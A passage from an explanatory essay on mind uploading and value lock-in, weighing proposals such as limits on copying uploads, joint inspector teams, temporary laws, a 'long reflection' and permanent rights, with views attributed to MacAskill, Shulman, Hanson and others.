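| Consulting a stored mind | Shows how far values have moved | Gives the dead a veto over the living |
| Inspecting uploads' thoughts | Finds uploads that have become dangerous | Finds dissidents before they act |
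| Limiting copies | Stops one kind of upload from taking over | Stops a new movement from growing |
| A central authority | Controls harmful competition | Removes the rivals who might have replaced it |

The effects of these tools depend on who controls them and which changes they allow. A stored copy of Ann that can only tell people how much they have changed is useful against drift. If the copy can overrule them, her opinions on the day of the scan govern everyone who comes later. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Its guardians would have to block bribery and secret edits without blocking arguments they disliked.

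### Ways to keep the future open

Cortese favours a safeguard made up of many independent minds that can correct one another. Uploads would need different origins, separate hardware and enough strength to survive a disagreement. Strong defences would help them survive, but could also cause another kind of lock-in. If nobody could ever conquer anybody else, whoever held the most territory or computers when the defences became strong might keep them indefinitely. MacAskill worries that this could happen with whole star systems.

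Limits on copying would stop one upload from filling an army or an electorate. Like Bostrom's tax on variants that crowd out the rest, they would have to apply almost everywhere to work. Shulman thinks an upload economy could double within weeks, so countries might drop their limits to keep up with a country that had none. He also doubts that governments could enforce the limits without uploaded police, perhaps copies chosen for their stable values, and a dictator would want copies like these too.

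To address distrust between countries, he proposes joint teams of inspectors. Each country would supply copies of someone it trusted, and any inspector could raise the alarm. The inspectors' messages would be short and public, to make it hard to hide codes in them. The teams would regularly be reset to their saved states, so they could not carry military secrets home. This might work between two countries that both wanted the limits to hold, but it would do little to protect citizens if the governments agreed to oppress them.

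Governments could also limit themselves to reversible steps. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the collection that includes MacAskill's 2025 essay, lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill cautions that nobody has vetted his proposals deeply. An expiry date works only if someone can enforce it against rulers who want to stay, and rulers can reach lock-in escape velocity through one temporary extension after another.

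Setting a law's expiry date also means choosing between subjective and calendar years, a choice that also arises with votes for copies. If an emergency law expired after ten subjective years for uploads running at 1,000 times human speed, biological people would have less than four days to decide whether to renew it.

MacAskill's most ambitious proposal is a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe and then spends many centuries debating what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. Fast uploads could finish the debate within months, but biological people could hardly take part. The debate would need protection from wars and from anyone who wanted to act early. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", since people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

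Hanson thinks a long reflection would be more dangerous than MacAskill realises. He argues that a central power strong enough to enforce centuries of reflection could itself fix values in place, and would probably make them converge faster than competition would. He also doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change people's values in the past. To answer him, supporters of a long reflection would need an authority that could stop attacks but couldn't decide who won the debate, and a way to dismiss that authority.

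Some people would accept a limited lock-in for what it protects. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good to make basic human rights permanent or to rule out certain weapons forever. A society that could never lock anything in could not guarantee that slavery would never return. Shulman points out that the same loyal copies could enforce either a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent tyranny, so the outcome depends heavily on who writes the rules and how well they understand what they are making permanent.

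The safest rules to fix in place are probably those that help people correct other rules, such as the right to criticise rulers and vote them out. Even these would need interpreting, for example to decide whether copies get votes. More specific protections are riskier, because people may protect the wrong thing. The US Constitution originally barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. That protection expired, and Congress banned the trade from the first day it could. If the founders had been able to upload James Madison, who owned slaves, and give him a permanent veto, later Americans would have needed his consent to abolish slavery itself.
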